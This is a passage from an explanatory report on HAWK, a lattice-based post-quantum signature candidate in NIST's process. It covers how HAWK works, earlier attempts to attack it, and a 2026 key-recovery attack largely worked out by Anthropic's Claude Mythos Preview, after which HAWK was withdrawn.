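# HAWK's withdrawal from NIST's post-quantum signature process after the Claude Mythos attack

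## What was HAWK, and what was it a candidate for?

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key sign a message and anyone with the matching public key check the signature. Its ten designers meant it to be post-quantum, meaning secure even against an attacker with a large quantum computer. By May 2026 it was one of nine schemes left in a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is holding to find new signature standards. On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had largely worked out. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

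Anthropic pointed out in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that no software had to change, because nobody had deployed HAWK. The larger HAWK keys also remain impractical to break. But the attack reduced HAWK's security margin to far below what its designers had promised and NIST had asked for.

### Why NIST wanted more signature schemes

Most people rely on digital signatures every day without noticing. A browser checks one when it opens a secure page, to make sure it has reached the real site. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists remote logins, document signing, code signing and firmware updates among the other uses NIST has in mind. Anyone who could forge the signature on a firmware update could install their own code on every device that accepts it.

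Nearly all of today's digital signatures rely on RSA or elliptic curves. Recovering an RSA secret key from the public one requires factoring a very large number, and recovering an elliptic-curve key requires solving a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Ordinary computers can do neither at the key sizes in use. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do both in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the key's length, so longer keys would offer little protection. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break real keys, but replacing the cryptography in the world's software takes many years, so the replacement has to start well before such a machine exists.

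NIST began looking for replacements in December 2016. After three rounds of public analysis, it picked the signature schemes ML-DSA, FN-DSA and SLH-DSA (formerly Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+). It also picked ML-KEM (formerly Kyber) for agreeing on encryption keys. The slides *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025) summarize the trade-offs between the signature schemes. ML-DSA is the general-purpose choice, simple to implement and moderate in size. FN-DSA uses less bandwidth and its signatures are fast to check, but it is harder to implement. SLH-DSA has solid security but longer signatures.

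ML-DSA and FN-DSA both depend on hard problems about structured lattices, which the next part explains. A breakthrough against such lattices could break both and leave only SLH-DSA, which has large signatures. To diversify, NIST announced in July 2022 that it would call for more signature schemes. It was especially interested in general-purpose schemes that did not use structured lattices, and in schemes with short signatures and fast verification. A lattice scheme could enter only if it offered at least one large performance advantage over both Dilithium and Falcon.

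Fifty teams submitted packages by the deadline of 1 June 2023, and in July NIST accepted 40 of them, seven of which were lattice schemes. At that stage, Alagic and colleagues explain, NIST checked only that submissions were complete and did not consider their security. In October 2024 NIST kept 14 candidates, and HAWK was the only lattice scheme among them. On 14 May 2026 NIST cut the field to nine, including HAWK, as announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). NIST expected the third round to last about two years, and teams could still revise their designs during it. NIST's candidate page, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, still lists HAWK as the only lattice scheme, with a note that its team has withdrawn it.

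HAWK was an odd candidate because NIST had set up the competition mostly to get away from structured lattices, and HAWK was a structured-lattice scheme that had stayed in on its merits. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a talk to a cryptography workshop, Saarinen (2026) remarks that many people saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, though its security has a different foundation.

### Lattices, good bases and bad ones

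A lattice is a regular grid of points. The simplest one in the plane consists of all points with whole-number coordinates, like the corners on squared paper. A basis is a set of vectors (arrows from the origin) whose sums and differences, with repeats allowed, give every point of the lattice. The obvious basis for squared paper is (1,0) and (0,1).

The pair (5,2) and (7,3) is also a basis for the same grid. Three copies of (5,2) minus two copies of (7,3) give (1,0), and five copies of (7,3) minus seven of (5,2) give (0,1), so combinations of the two vectors reach every point. It is a bad basis because its vectors are long and point in almost the same direction, less than one and a half degrees apart. Rounding finds the lattice point nearest to a given spot if the basis is good, but it can give a point far from that spot if the basis is bad.

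The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to find the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, given a basis for it. This is easy in two dimensions. For example, if the basis is (5,2) and (7,3), subtracting the first vector from the second gives (2,1), and subtracting (2,1) twice from (5,2) gives (1,0). No nonzero vector in the lattice is shorter. In hundreds of dimensions there are far too many combinations to try, and the running time of the best known methods grows exponentially with the dimension. As far as anyone knows, this is also true for quantum computers, and post-quantum lattice cryptography depends on this difficulty.

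Attackers therefore do not usually try to solve SVP for the whole lattice at once. They use lattice reduction, which extends the subtraction trick to many dimensions. The standard algorithm, BKZ, takes one block of the basis at a time, solves SVP exactly inside that block, uses the answer to shorten the basis, then moves to the next block. Larger blocks yield shorter vectors, but the running time is exponential in the block size (van Gent and Pulles, *HAWK*, 2025). So cryptographers measure a lattice scheme's strength by the smallest block size that reveals the secret. The designers report on the Hawk website that the July attack roughly halves this block size for HAWK.

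### Costs as powers of two

Cryptographers state the work an attack requires as a power of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles the work. A processor that carries out a billion steps a second takes about 18 minutes to complete 2^40 steps and about 585 years to complete 2^64. Halving the exponent from 128 to 64 reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

NIST defines five security categories by comparing the computation needed to break a scheme with the computation needed for a standard task. For categories 1, 3 and 5, the task is to find a key of AES, the most widely used encryption cipher, by trying every possible key of 128, 192 and 256 bits respectively. (For categories 2 and 4, it is to find two inputs with the same hash, a short digital fingerprint.) In its calls for proposals, NIST estimated that the AES searches take about 2^143, 2^207 and 2^272 gates,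 a gate being one elementary logical operation in a circuit. These figures are higher than 2^128, 2^192 and 2^256, the numbers of possible keys, because testing each key takes roughly 2^15 or 2^16 gates. NIST asked entrants to concentrate on categories 1 to 3 and recommended at least one set of parameters in category 4 or 5.

HAWK had two parameter sets for real use, HAWK-512 for category 1 and HAWK-1024 for category 5. The designers also published HAWK-256, a deliberately weak set with an estimated strength of around 64 bits, for attackers to practise on.

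### A grid that everybody knows, turned by a secret rotation

Most signature schemes in this family, including Falcon, start from a random lattice for which only the owner has a good basis. HAWK gives every user the same lattice, the integer grid, in 1,024 dimensions for HAWK-512 and 2,048 for HAWK-1024. Everyone knows a perfect basis for that grid, so the secret has to be elsewhere. The designers' slides (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, *HAWK*) describe the idea as "put the randomness not in the lattice, but in its rotation."

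Van Gent and Pulles (Pulles is one of HAWK's designers) explain it in stages. If the owner publishes a bad basis of the grid, this hides nothing, because anyone can use the obvious good basis instead. If the owner first rotates the grid by a secret amount, an attacker sees a bad basis of a tilted grid and no longer knows which way the grid lines run. But rotations involve numbers whose decimals never end, and computing with them needs floating-point arithmetic, which is awkward to do securely and which many small chips lack.

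HAWK avoids the fractions by publishing only the inner products of the basis vectors. You compute the inner product of two vectors by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. For (5,2) and (7,3), the inner products are 29 (the first vector with itself), 41 (the first with the second) and 58 (the second with itself). These numbers determine the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, but not their direction, so rotating both vectors together leaves the numbers unchanged. A table of these inner products is called a Gram matrix. HAWK's public key is a Gram matrix, and the secret key is the basis used to compute it.

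Recovering the secret key then means finding whole-number vectors that have the published inner products. This is a form of the lattice isomorphism problem (LIP), which is to find the rotation that carries one given description of a lattice to another. The attacker has a matrix Q and wants a whole-number matrix V such that V-transposed times V equals Q. V need not be the owner's matrix, because any V that satisfies this equation will sign just as well, according to the scheme's specification, *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025).

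A basis of a 1,024-dimensional grid has 1,024 vectors, and the table of their inner products has over a million entries, far too many for a public key. So the designers added structure. The secret key consists of four polynomials f, g, F and G, each with n whole-number coefficients, where n is 512 for HAWK-512. One multiplies them under the rule that X^n counts as −1. Multiplying by X then just shifts the coefficients along by one place and flips the sign of the one that wraps around, so a pair of polynomials stands for n vectors at once, and four polynomials stand for the whole basis. To make a key, the owner draws f and g at random with small coefficients (between −4 and 4 in HAWK-512) and then solves

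fG − gF = 1

for F and G, starting again if there is no solution. The toy basis above is the case n = 1, with f = 5, g = 2, F = 7 and G = 3, and indeed 5 × 3 − 2 × 7 = 1. This equation also saves space. The owner of the toy key need publish only 29 and 41, because anyone can compute the third entry as (41 × 41 + 1)/29 = 58. A HAWK-512 public key takes up 1,024 bytes and a signature 555.

### Signing and checking

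Only the owner of a HAWK key can translate between the public key's coordinates and the plain grid, and signing uses this ability. The owner has no better basis of the grid than anyone else.

The signer hashes the message together with a salt, a fresh random string, to get a list h of zeros and ones. The signer must then find a vector w whose entries are odd where h has a one and even where h has a zero, and which is short when measured with the public table.

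If the hash is h = (1,0), the signer uses the toy key to translate it into the plain grid as one copy of (5,2) and none of (7,3). The result is (5,2), whose first coordinate is odd and second is even. The signer can easily find a short vector with that pattern on the plain grid, for instance (1,0). Translating it back gives w = (3,−2), since three copies of (5,2) minus two of (7,3) make (1,0). The signature consists of s = (h − w)/2, here (−1,1), and the salt.

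To check the signature, a verifier recomputes h from the message and the salt, then recovers w as h − 2s = (3,−2). Using only public numbers, the verifier computes w's squared length as 9 × 29 − 12 × 41 + 4 × 58 = 1, which is short enough for the signature to pass. Someone without the key who offered h as w would get a squared length of 29. A forger could find a better answer by hand in two dimensions, but doing so in 1,024 dimensions is much harder.

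In the toy example, the signature reveals one of the shortest vectors in the lattice, which would make a real scheme insecure. A real signer draws every coordinate at random from a bell-shaped distribution over the even or the odd numbers. For HAWK-512, the resulting vector has length about 82, while the shortest vectors have length 1, and the checker accepts anything up to about 91. Since −w is as short as w, HAWK accepts only one of the two signs, which prevents a stranger from turning one valid signature into a second one on the same message.

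HAWK was fast because its lattice is the integer grid, which lets the signer draw each coordinate separately from one of two small fixed tables, whatever the key. Other lattices do not allow this. Ducas, Postlethwaite and colleagues (2022) introduced the scheme in *Hawk* and timed a signature at 50 microseconds, against 193 for Falcon at the same size, on a processor with fast vector instructions. In plain reference code, HAWK was nearly fifteen times as fast. It uses only whole-number arithmetic, and HAWK-512 needs at most 14 kilobytes of memory, so it would have suited smart cards and small embedded chips.

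### Two assumptions, and what the parameters rested on

An attacker could try to recover the secret key or to forge signatures without it. The designers linked the difficulty of each attack to a different mathematical problem.

Recovering the key is an instance of what they call smLIP, the search version of the lattice isomorphism problem for lattices with extra algebraic structure, which in HAWK is the polynomial structure. Researchers had studied the problem for the plain integer grid for a couple of decades, but building cryptography on it was newer, especially with the added structure. Bos and colleagues list this newness among HAWK's limitations.

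Bos and colleagues prove that anyone who can forge HAWK signatures can also solve the "one more short vector" problem, omSVP. In this problem, the attacker gets the public key and a supply of random short vectors, much like those that real signatures reveal, and has to produce another short vector that does not follow trivially from them. The proof covers strong forgery, in which even a second signature on an already signed message counts as a forgery.

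The proof offers less reassurance than it seems to because, as the designers acknowledged, omSVP is easy at HAWK's actual parameters. The first basis vector behind a HAWK-512 public key has length roughly 46, well under the limit of 91, so an attacker can submit it and win the game immediately. This does not forge a signature, which requires a short vector with the odd-even pattern that the hash dictates. Larger keys would have made omSVP hard, but the designers chose to keep the keys smaller. In 2025 they also had to amend the definition of omSVP, after other researchers found a symmetry that let an attacker win the original game outright. They saw the proof as a way to show that the design had no structural flaw, and relied on experiments with attacks to show that the parameters were large enough.

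So HAWK's security level depended on an estimate of how hard the best known attack would be. All practical lattice schemes rely on such estimates to some degree, and the July attack overturned HAWK's.

The designers ran BKZ on rotated integer grids of up to about 260 dimensions and recorded the block size at which it first found a vector of length 1, since one such vector counts as a break. The block size was about 37 less than half the dimension, close to what a published simulator predicted, so they used the simulator to extrapolate to full-size keys. If f and g were too small, the public key would already amount to a partly reduced basis, which would make an attack easier. Key generation therefore rejects any pair shorter than the vectors an attacker would find just before succeeding.

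For HAWK-512, the simulator gave a block size of 452, which a known shortcut for solving SVP reduces to 412. Published estimates for a single SVP call of about that size are 2^141 gates. One pass of BKZ needs at least 512 (2^9) such calls, which brings the total to 2^150 gates. The same steps for HAWK-1024 give 2^288.

| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | challenge for attackers | category 1 | category 5 |
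| Dimension of the lattice | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Block size to recover the key (with shortcut) | 211 (187) | 452 (412) | 940 (873) |
| Block size to forge a signature (with shortcut) | 211 (187) | 452 (412) | 1,009 (938) |
| Estimated cost of the cheapest attack | around 64 bits | 2^150 gates | 2^288 gates |
| NIST's yardstick | none | 2^143 gates | 2^272 gates |

By these figures, HAWK-512 exceeded its category's requirement by a factor of 2^7, or 128, and HAWK-1024 by a factor of 2^16. Bos and colleagues kept the estimates conservative by rounding block sizes down, leaving out some known overheads, and ignoring the memory an attacker would need, which for HAWK-512 is more than 2^100 bits.

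The weak spot was that the designers' tools treated a HAWK key as an ordinary, unstructured lattice because, as the designers wrote, they did not know how to exploit its structure. They tested structured keys alongside unstructured ones, and both were equally hard for BKZ to break. But BKZ does not use the structure, so the tests could not show whether a cleverer method could exploit it.

### NIST's verdict in May 2026

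In IR 8610 (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026), NIST gave its reasons for keeping HAWK. In the passage Saarinen quotes, NIST credits HAWK's strong performance and its need for only integer arithmetic. It also encourages further analysis of HAWK's security assumptions, particularly smLIP over cyclotomic fields, the family of number systems that HAWK's polynomials come from. In Saarinen's reading, HAWK's proofs became more rigorous between 2022 and 2025, while their hardness assumptions became less clean.

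NIST also wrote in the report that a primary challenge for HAWK and for SQIsign, another of the nine candidates, would be "a more complete understanding of their relatively novel security assumptions". John Mattsson pointed to this statement on NIST's public mailing list, in the thread under NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), and inferred that NIST was unlikely to standardize either scheme without yet another round. Daniel Apon replied that the analysis sounded like a job for the international research community, with NIST as the judge.

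## How close had researchers come to breaking HAWK before July 2026?

Researchers had been studying HAWK since 2022. On 27 July 2026 the best published attack on a HAWK key was still the one the designers had used to set their parameters. That attack ignores HAWK's polynomial structure. In 2023 Léo Ducas, one of the designers, proved that an attacker can recover a hidden grid by repeatedly solving the shortest vector problem (SVP) in half the grid's dimension plus one, which is 513 dimensions for HAWK-512. Straznickas and Weis, the Anthropic researchers who published the July attack, note in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026) that Ducas's result did not improve on the block sizes in HAWK's specification.

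Several groups had come near to doing better, most of them by working on the polynomial structure.

### Close relatives of HAWK's problem fell

Module-LIP is the lattice isomorphism problem for lattices built from polynomials. Its difficulty depends on the rank, which is the number of polynomials in each basis vector, and on the number field, which sets the rule for multiplying them. HAWK has rank 2, because its vectors are pairs such as (f, g), and its multiplication rule treats X^n as −1.

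The rank-1 case is easy. In 2002 Craig Gentry and Michael Szydlo published a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers a secret polynomial f from a basis for the multiples of f and the product of f with its conjugate (f with X replaced by 1/X). They used it against an early lattice scheme, the revised NTRU Signature Scheme (R-NSS). The algorithm does not work directly on pairs of polynomials, which HAWK uses, so it did not break HAWK.

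At the Eurocrypt conference in May 2024, Guilhem Mureau, Alice Pellet-Mary and two colleagues broke the rank-2 case for some number fields. The toy key from the previous part shows how. Its secret vector is (5,2), and the first public number is 5² + 2² = 29. An attacker can look for whole numbers x and y with x² + y² = 29. There are eight solutions, 5 and 2 in either order with any signs, and one of them is the secret. Mureau and colleagues did the same with elements of a totally real number field, where conjugation changes nothing and the public entry is again a sum of two squares. They could always switch to a similar equation with few solutions, which made the attack fast, though its running time rests on heuristics.

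In HAWK's field, each polynomial splits into two parts, like the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, so a pair of polynomials gives a sum of four squares. Such sums have many more solutions than sums of two squares. For a prime p that is one more than a multiple of four, the two-square equation has eight solutions, while the four-square equation has 8(p + 1). For example, 29 is a sum of four squares in 240 ways. In *Ideally hawkward*, Chevignard and Mureau (2025) examined whether the method could still work for HAWK and concluded that the attacker would very probably have to search too large a set.

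By then Bill Allombert, Pellet-Mary and Wessel van Woerden, another of HAWK's designers, had extended the break to every field with at least one real embedding. An embedding replaces X with an ordinary number that satisfies the field's rule. A field with the rule X³ = 2 has a real embedding, because X can be the real cube root of 2. HAWK-512's rule is X^512 = −1. An even power of a real number is never negative, so HAWK-512's field has no real embedding and the attack does not apply to it.

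In a talk in Bordeaux in June 2025, Pulles said that HAWK had "dodged two bullets", meaning the Gentry–Szydlo algorithm and the attacks that need a real embedding. These results did not reduce HAWK's security by even one bit. But they showed that module-LIP of rank 2 is not hard in general, so the hardness of HAWK's version had to come from its particular field.

### One quaternion instead of two polynomials

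Clémence Chevignard, Mureau, Pellet-Mary and others found a way to reduce the problem behind HAWK to one resembling a rank-1 problem. Chevignard (2025) presented the result at Eurocrypt in May 2025, in the talk *A reduction from Hawk to the principal ideal problem in a quaternion algebra*.

Quaternions extend the complex numbers with a second square root of −1, called j, for which ij = −ji. The natural measure of a quaternion's size is a sum of four squares, the same expression that HAWK's public key contains. The secret pair of polynomials can therefore be written as a single quaternion α, and recovering the key means finding α from its size and the set of all its multiples. Gentry and Szydlo solved this problem for ordinary polynomials.

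The Gentry–Szydlo algorithm requires multiplication to give the same result in either order, which isn't true of quaternions, and nobody knew how to get around this. Mureau and Pellet-Mary report in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK* (2026) that the best known method for the quaternion problem solves SVP in the full dimension of the lattice, 1,024 for HAWK-512, which is much worse than attacking HAWK directly. The reduction therefore did not weaken HAWK, but it showed attackers that a version of Gentry–Szydlo for quaternions would break it in polynomial time.

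At Eurocrypt 2026, Cong Ling of Imperial College London and colleagues proposed an algorithm that halves the dimension of a related quaternion problem. Looking back after the attack, Ling wrote in a 30 July post to NIST's mailing list, which Saarinen reproduces, that this potentially reduces HAWK-n to SVP in dimension n, for lattices with a special "ideal" structure. For HAWK-512 that would be 512 dimensions, one fewer than Ducas's theorem already gave.

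Others looked for an easier task that would be enough to recover a key. Van Gent and van Woerden generalized a method from 2003 and applied it to HAWK's lattice. With their version, an attacker who could tell certain related lattices apart could also find the secret rotation, but they gave no method for telling those lattices apart.

### The symmetry that broke omSVP

Hengyi Luo, Kaijie Jiang, Yanbin Pan and Anyu Wang found a fault in omSVP, the problem behind HAWK's security proof, and presented it at the Asiacrypt conference in December 2024. In omSVP, the attacker sees short vectors and has to produce a new one.

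The designers had to define "new" because anyone can turn a vector w into −w, or multiply it by X, without changing its length. The original definition excluded only these changes.

Luo and colleagues found another. The plain grid looks the same after a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (y, −x). (For HAWK's polynomials, the turn also conjugates both entries.) An attacker sees the grid only through the public key but can still carry out this turn, because the formula requires only the inverse of the public table. In the toy example, the signature revealed the vector (3,−2), which has length 1. Turning it gives (−2,−3), and multiplying by the inverse of the table gives (7,−5). By the public table, the squared length of (7,−5) is 49 × 29 − 70 × 41 + 25 × 58 = 1, so the attacker has found another vector of the shortest length without the secret key.

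An attacker could therefore win the original omSVP game by asking for one vector and returning it rotated by a quarter turn. The designers' security proof offers no assurance if anyone can win the game.

This did not lead to a forgery. Both entries of the vector (7,−5) are odd, so it could only sign a message whose hash is (1,1). An attacker would still have to find such a message, which is infeasible at full size, where 1,024 bits must match. The symmetry did not reveal any keys either. For the second round, the designers changed the definition so that a vector and its quarter turns count as the same, and updated the proof accordingly.

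The amended assumption depended on its list of free moves being complete. If someone found another free move, the designers would, at best, have to amend the assumption again.

### What one more automorphism would be worth

In the spring of 2025, Van Gent and Pulles asked which symmetries of the hidden grid an attacker can compute more easily than the key itself, and how much such a symmetry would help the attacker.

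Such a symmetry is called an automorphism, a transformation that maps the lattice onto itself and preserves lengths. The grid in the plane has eight: four rotations (by zero, one, two or three quarter turns) and four reflections. In higher dimensions, an automorphism of the grid can put the coordinates in any order and flip any of their signs. The number of automorphisms of the grid behind HAWK-512 has nearly 3,000 digits.

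The automorphisms of the plain grid are easy to list, but writing one in the coordinates of the public key is hard because it seems to require the secret basis. Multiplication by powers of X and the quarter turn of Luo and colleagues are exceptions. Together they give 2,048 automorphisms of HAWK-512's lattice that anyone can compute, and van Gent and Pulles call these trivial.

They proved that an attacker who knows any one automorphism outside this list can build a smaller lattice in polynomial time. This lattice has at most half as many dimensions as the original and contains a vector of length at most √2. The attacker can compute a working secret key from such a vector, also in polynomial time.

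The toy example illustrates all of this. Its four rotations are trivial, but its four reflections are not. Suppose the attacker learns how the reflection that swaps the grid's two coordinates looks in the public key's coordinates. It sends (x, y) to (−29x − 40y, 21x + 29y). The vectors it leaves in place satisfy x = −29x − 40y, so they are the multiples of (4,−3). The attacker now has to search only one dimension instead of two, and the shortest vector there is clearly (4,−3), with squared length 2. Its quarter turn is (−10,7), and adding the two and halving the result gives (−3,2), which has length 1. The quarter turn of that is (−7,5), at right angles to it in the hidden grid. From these last two vectors, the attacker knows where the grid lines run and can sign as well as the owner.

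In 1,024 dimensions, the vectors that an automorphism leaves in place can form a lattice of several hundred dimensions. If they take up more than half the dimensions, the attacker instead uses the lattice at right angles to them, which takes up the rest. Finding the short vector still requires lattice reduction. Van Gent and Pulles estimated that BKZ needs a block size of n/2 + 1, or 257 for HAWK-512, about half what the same kind of estimate gives for the whole grid. Because BKZ's running time is exponential in the block size, the attack would take roughly the square root of the previous time, and HAWK would lose about half its bits of security. The block-size estimate is heuristic, like the designers' own estimates, but experiments had already supported the heuristic for the integer grid.

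Half is also the worst case for the attacker. A random shuffle of 1,024 coordinates breaks up into seven or eight cycles on average, and the vectors it leaves in place span at most one dimension per cycle. An attacker who obtained a random automorphism would then face SVP in a handful of dimensions, which a laptop solves immediately. Van Gent and Pulles thought it unreasonable to assume that the automorphism would be random, because one that someone finds is more likely to be highly structured, like the quarter turn. But they pointed out that combining a structured automorphism with the trivial ones at random might produce something close to a random one. They came to believe that breaking HAWK is in practice about as hard as finding one nontrivial automorphism.

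How reassuring this was depended on whether one already believed that HAWK's keys were hard to recover. If they are, then nontrivial automorphisms must be hard to find, and the amended list in omSVP is complete for practical purposes. Van Gent and Pulles leaned towards this view. In their abstract, they presented the result as support for the new definition and wrote that the work "does not affect the security of HAWK" (van Gent and Pulles). But the same theorem also gives an attacker a plan, which is to look for a nontrivial automorphism. They conceded that "it may just as well be that smLIP is easier than is currently assumed", and Pulles ended the Bordeaux talk with a slide of two possible worlds, one where HAWK is secure because nobody can feasibly find another automorphism and one where somebody finds one.

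By June 2025, researchers, including one of HAWK's designers, had published the second half of an attack on HAWK. The first half was still missing: a way to find the automorphism with less computation than breaking the key directly. Claude Mythos Preview found one a year later.

### Leaks and weak keys

Researchers also found weaknesses in HAWK that did not affect the lattice problem. *HAWK with Hint* (Chi, Lee and Lee, 2026) showed how to recover a secret key in polynomial time by combining the public key with physical leakage, such as a device might give off while it draws the random coordinates for a signature. The paper considered leaks of whole coefficients, of their signs only, and of signs with errors. An attacker needs measurements from the signing device, so the attack matters for smart cards. Nearly every signature scheme faces some version of it, and protection depends on how engineers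 build and shield the device.

On 21 June 2026, Quang Dao of Carnegie Mellon University and LayerZero Labs submitted a paper about signers who cheat with their own keys. HAWK's specification claimed some security properties that cover such cases, known as "beyond unforgeability" (BUFF) properties. For example, a signer should not be able to produce one signature that fits two different messages and later choose which one to claim as signed.

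Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, found that the reference verifier hardly checks a public key beyond decoding it. A dishonest signer can therefore register a degenerate key that makes an all-zero signature valid for practically any message. The verifier only checks whether a vector w is short according to the public table, so whoever supplies the table decides what counts as short. An all-zero signature leaves w equal to the hash h. With the table for the untilted grid, the length of h for HAWK-512 is about 23, well under the limit of about 91.

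Dao used such keys to break three of the claimed properties and traced the error to an earlier published proof, which had left out one case and in three steps assumed, without saying so, that keys were honestly generated. Honest key generation already rejects keys like these. Dao proved that an extra check, in which the verifier enforces the same lower bound, restores one of the properties for the simplest kind of weak key, but did not claim that it repairs everything. The mistake was in a secondary claim, and none of this helps anyone forge an honest owner's signature.

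### The Guessing Game

In its May 2026 report, NIST wrote that the earlier module-LIP techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number fields, as Straznickas and Weis quote it. On 25 June, Ben Nelson, Joshua Limbrey, Cong Ling and Andrew Mendelsohn posted *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, which seemed to contradict this. It described an algorithm that would recover a HAWK key in polynomial time if four number-theoretic heuristics held. Such an attack would have been far worse for HAWK than what happened in July, because no practical increase in key size can protect a scheme from it.

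The attack starts from the quaternion problem of 2025. The same hidden grid has many public descriptions, and anyone can get a new one by changing the basis with a random matrix. Each description produces a different quaternion problem. A few of these are unusually easy because they reduce to a problem in a smaller field, where multiplication is commutative and a descendant of the Gentry–Szydlo algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. The attacker keeps changing the basis until an easy case turns up, which is why the paper is subtitled *a Guessing Game*.

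Each guess takes little compute, so the attack is fast if easy cases are common enough. Nelson and colleagues argued that about n³ calls to the solver would be enough. They called their heuristics very plausible but had not tested them, and wrote in the abstract that "we do not claim that HAWK is broken".

Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to implement the attack in small steps, checking each against the others. This took a few hundred prompts over 48 hours, according to an estimate in the later talk. In tests on tiny versions of HAWK, 17 of 2,467 attempts (about 0.7%) succeeded at n = 8, and none of 51 succeeded at n = 16.

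The n = 16 figure is weak evidence by itself. Even if the success rate had stayed at 0.7%, 51 attempts would have produced no success about 70% of the time. But the experiments led to the faulty step, the fourth heuristic, and that settled the matter. At one point the algorithm forms an ideal, a set that behaves like the multiples of a number. It can continue only if the ideal is principal, meaning that it actually consists of the multiples of a single element. Nelson and colleagues had argued that there were only about n candidates for this ideal, at least one of them principal, so a guess would succeed about once in n tries. They had left out the fractional ideals, which are very numerous.

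On 30 June, five days after posting, Nelson and colleagues added a correction to their abstract. They credited discussions with Daniel Apon and Saarinen, and accepted that the attack appears to take super-polynomial time, meaning that its running time outgrows every fixed power of n. Their other three heuristics had held up in independent experiments. Saarinen (2026) published the analysis on 5 July in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, with data that pointed to exponential growth. The paper includes a machine-checked proof, under explicitly stated assumptions, that the attack is at least super-polynomial. The attack therefore posed no threat to HAWK in that form. The rest of the method was sound, however, and the attack would have broken HAWK completely if the count of one set had been right.

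### A draft dated 17 July

At least one other attack existed before Anthropic published its own, but the public learned of it only afterwards. Mureau and Pellet-Mary cite a 2026 preprint, *Adjoint-lattice reduction for the HAWK gram-factor problem*, by Hengyi Luo, one of the four researchers who had found the quarter-turn symmetry. They report that its attack breaks HAWK by solving SVP in dimension 3n/4 + 1, which is 385 for HAWK-512, compared with 513 by Ducas's theorem.

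How Luo found the attack is less certain. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor, summarized the discussion on NIST's mailing list. It describes an attack disclosed there by a researcher who produced it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and implemented it with a coding agent. The draft was dated 17 July, and the attack used different mathematics from Anthropic's and achieved a weaker result. Qtonic Quantum does not name the researcher, but the attack is very probably Luo's, because Mureau and Pellet-Mary list only two attacks announced on the mailing list by then, Anthropic's and Luo's. The date and the role of GPT-5.6 still rest on the vendor's account.

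Luo's result alone would have caused trouble for HAWK. HAWK-512 exceeded its category's requirement by only seven bits, and an attack's exponent grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, so cutting the dimension by a quarter removes far more than seven bits of security.

Mureau and Pellet-Mary reached the same dimension of 385 by another route, in a paper posted on 30 July. They returned to the quaternion reduction they had both helped write for Eurocrypt 2025. There, the attacker looks for a hidden transformation of a four-dimensional space whose coordinates are elements of a number field. They noticed that the transformation leaves one of the four directions unchanged, because the elements in that direction commute with every quaternion. The attacker therefore has to search only the other three, which reduces the dimension to three quarters of its earlier value. For HAWK's lattice,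 everything the argument needs was already available in 2025.

The four years without a successful attack before July 2026 were thus weaker evidence of HAWK's security than they might seem. Its designers had already had to amend one assumption, and each attack on the keys had stopped at a specific obstacle that nobody had proved permanent. The attempts were also less varied than they looked. Straznickas and Weis write that, as far as they know, every earlier reduction of module-LIP used only one symmetry of the number field, complex conjugation. The field behind HAWK-512 has 512 symmetries, and the July attack used a different one.

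## What does the published attack prove, and how much weaker did it make HAWK?

The symmetry that Straznickas and Weis used replaces X with −X. HAWK multiplies polynomials under the rule that X^n counts as −1, and because n is even, (−X)^n counts as −1 too. The replacement therefore preserves sums and products. It flips the sign of every coefficient of an odd power of X, so 3 + 2X − X² + 4X³ becomes 3 − 2X − X² − 4X³. Lengths stay the same because a number and its negative have the same square.

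On HAWK's hidden grid, this flip is an automorphism that reverses half the coordinates and leaves the other half alone. Anyone can write it down in the grid's own coordinates, but an attacker works in the coordinates of the public key, where the flip looks different for every key. Straznickas and Weis found a way to compute it there with far less work than breaking the key directly. Because the flip is a nontrivial automorphism, the attacker can then use the 2025 result of van Gent and Pulles to get a working secret key from it.

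### The idea on the toy key

The toy key has n = 1, so it contains no X to replace, but reversing one coordinate of the plane can stand in for the flip. The owner, who knows the secret basis (5,2) and (7,3), can work out that reversing the second coordinate sends (x, y) to (29x + 42y, −20x − 29y) in the public coordinates. This map leaves only the multiples of (3,−2) in place and reverses only the multiples of (−7,5). Both vectors have length 1 by the public table. Anyone who has the formula therefore knows where the grid lines run.

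The attacker has to find the formula from the public numbers 29, 41 and 58. Every reflection of the grid sends (x, y) to (ax + by, cx − ay) for some whole numbers a, b and c, and it can preserve the public inner products only if

29b = 82a + 58c.

The unknowns appear only to the first power, so the sum or difference of two solutions is another solution, and the solutions form a lattice. The smallest value of a² + bc for any nonzero solution is 1. Exactly four solutions have this value, and they are the grid's four reflections. Finding a secret now means finding the shortest vectors of this second lattice, which anyone can write down from the public key.

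Two of the four reflections swap the coordinates. The attacker wants one of the other two, which change a coordinate's sign. The two kinds are easy to tell apart because changing a number's sign does not change whether it is odd or even. In the formula above, 29 and −29 are odd while 42 and −20 are even, the same pattern as in the formula that leaves every vector where it is. The formulas for the swaps do not have this pattern.

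This helps the attacker against HAWK because, with HAWK's polynomials, the second lattice has half as many dimensions as the grid. In the two-dimensional case, both have the same number of dimensions, so the attacker gains nothing.

### From 1,024 dimensions to 257

For a real key, the attacker looks for a table of four polynomials that expresses the flipped secret basis in terms of the original basis. For HAWK-512, the table has 2,048 unknown coefficients, but it must meet two conditions. Flipping the table must give its inverse, because a second flip undoes the first. The table must also be consistent with the public key and its flipped version, which anyone can compute.

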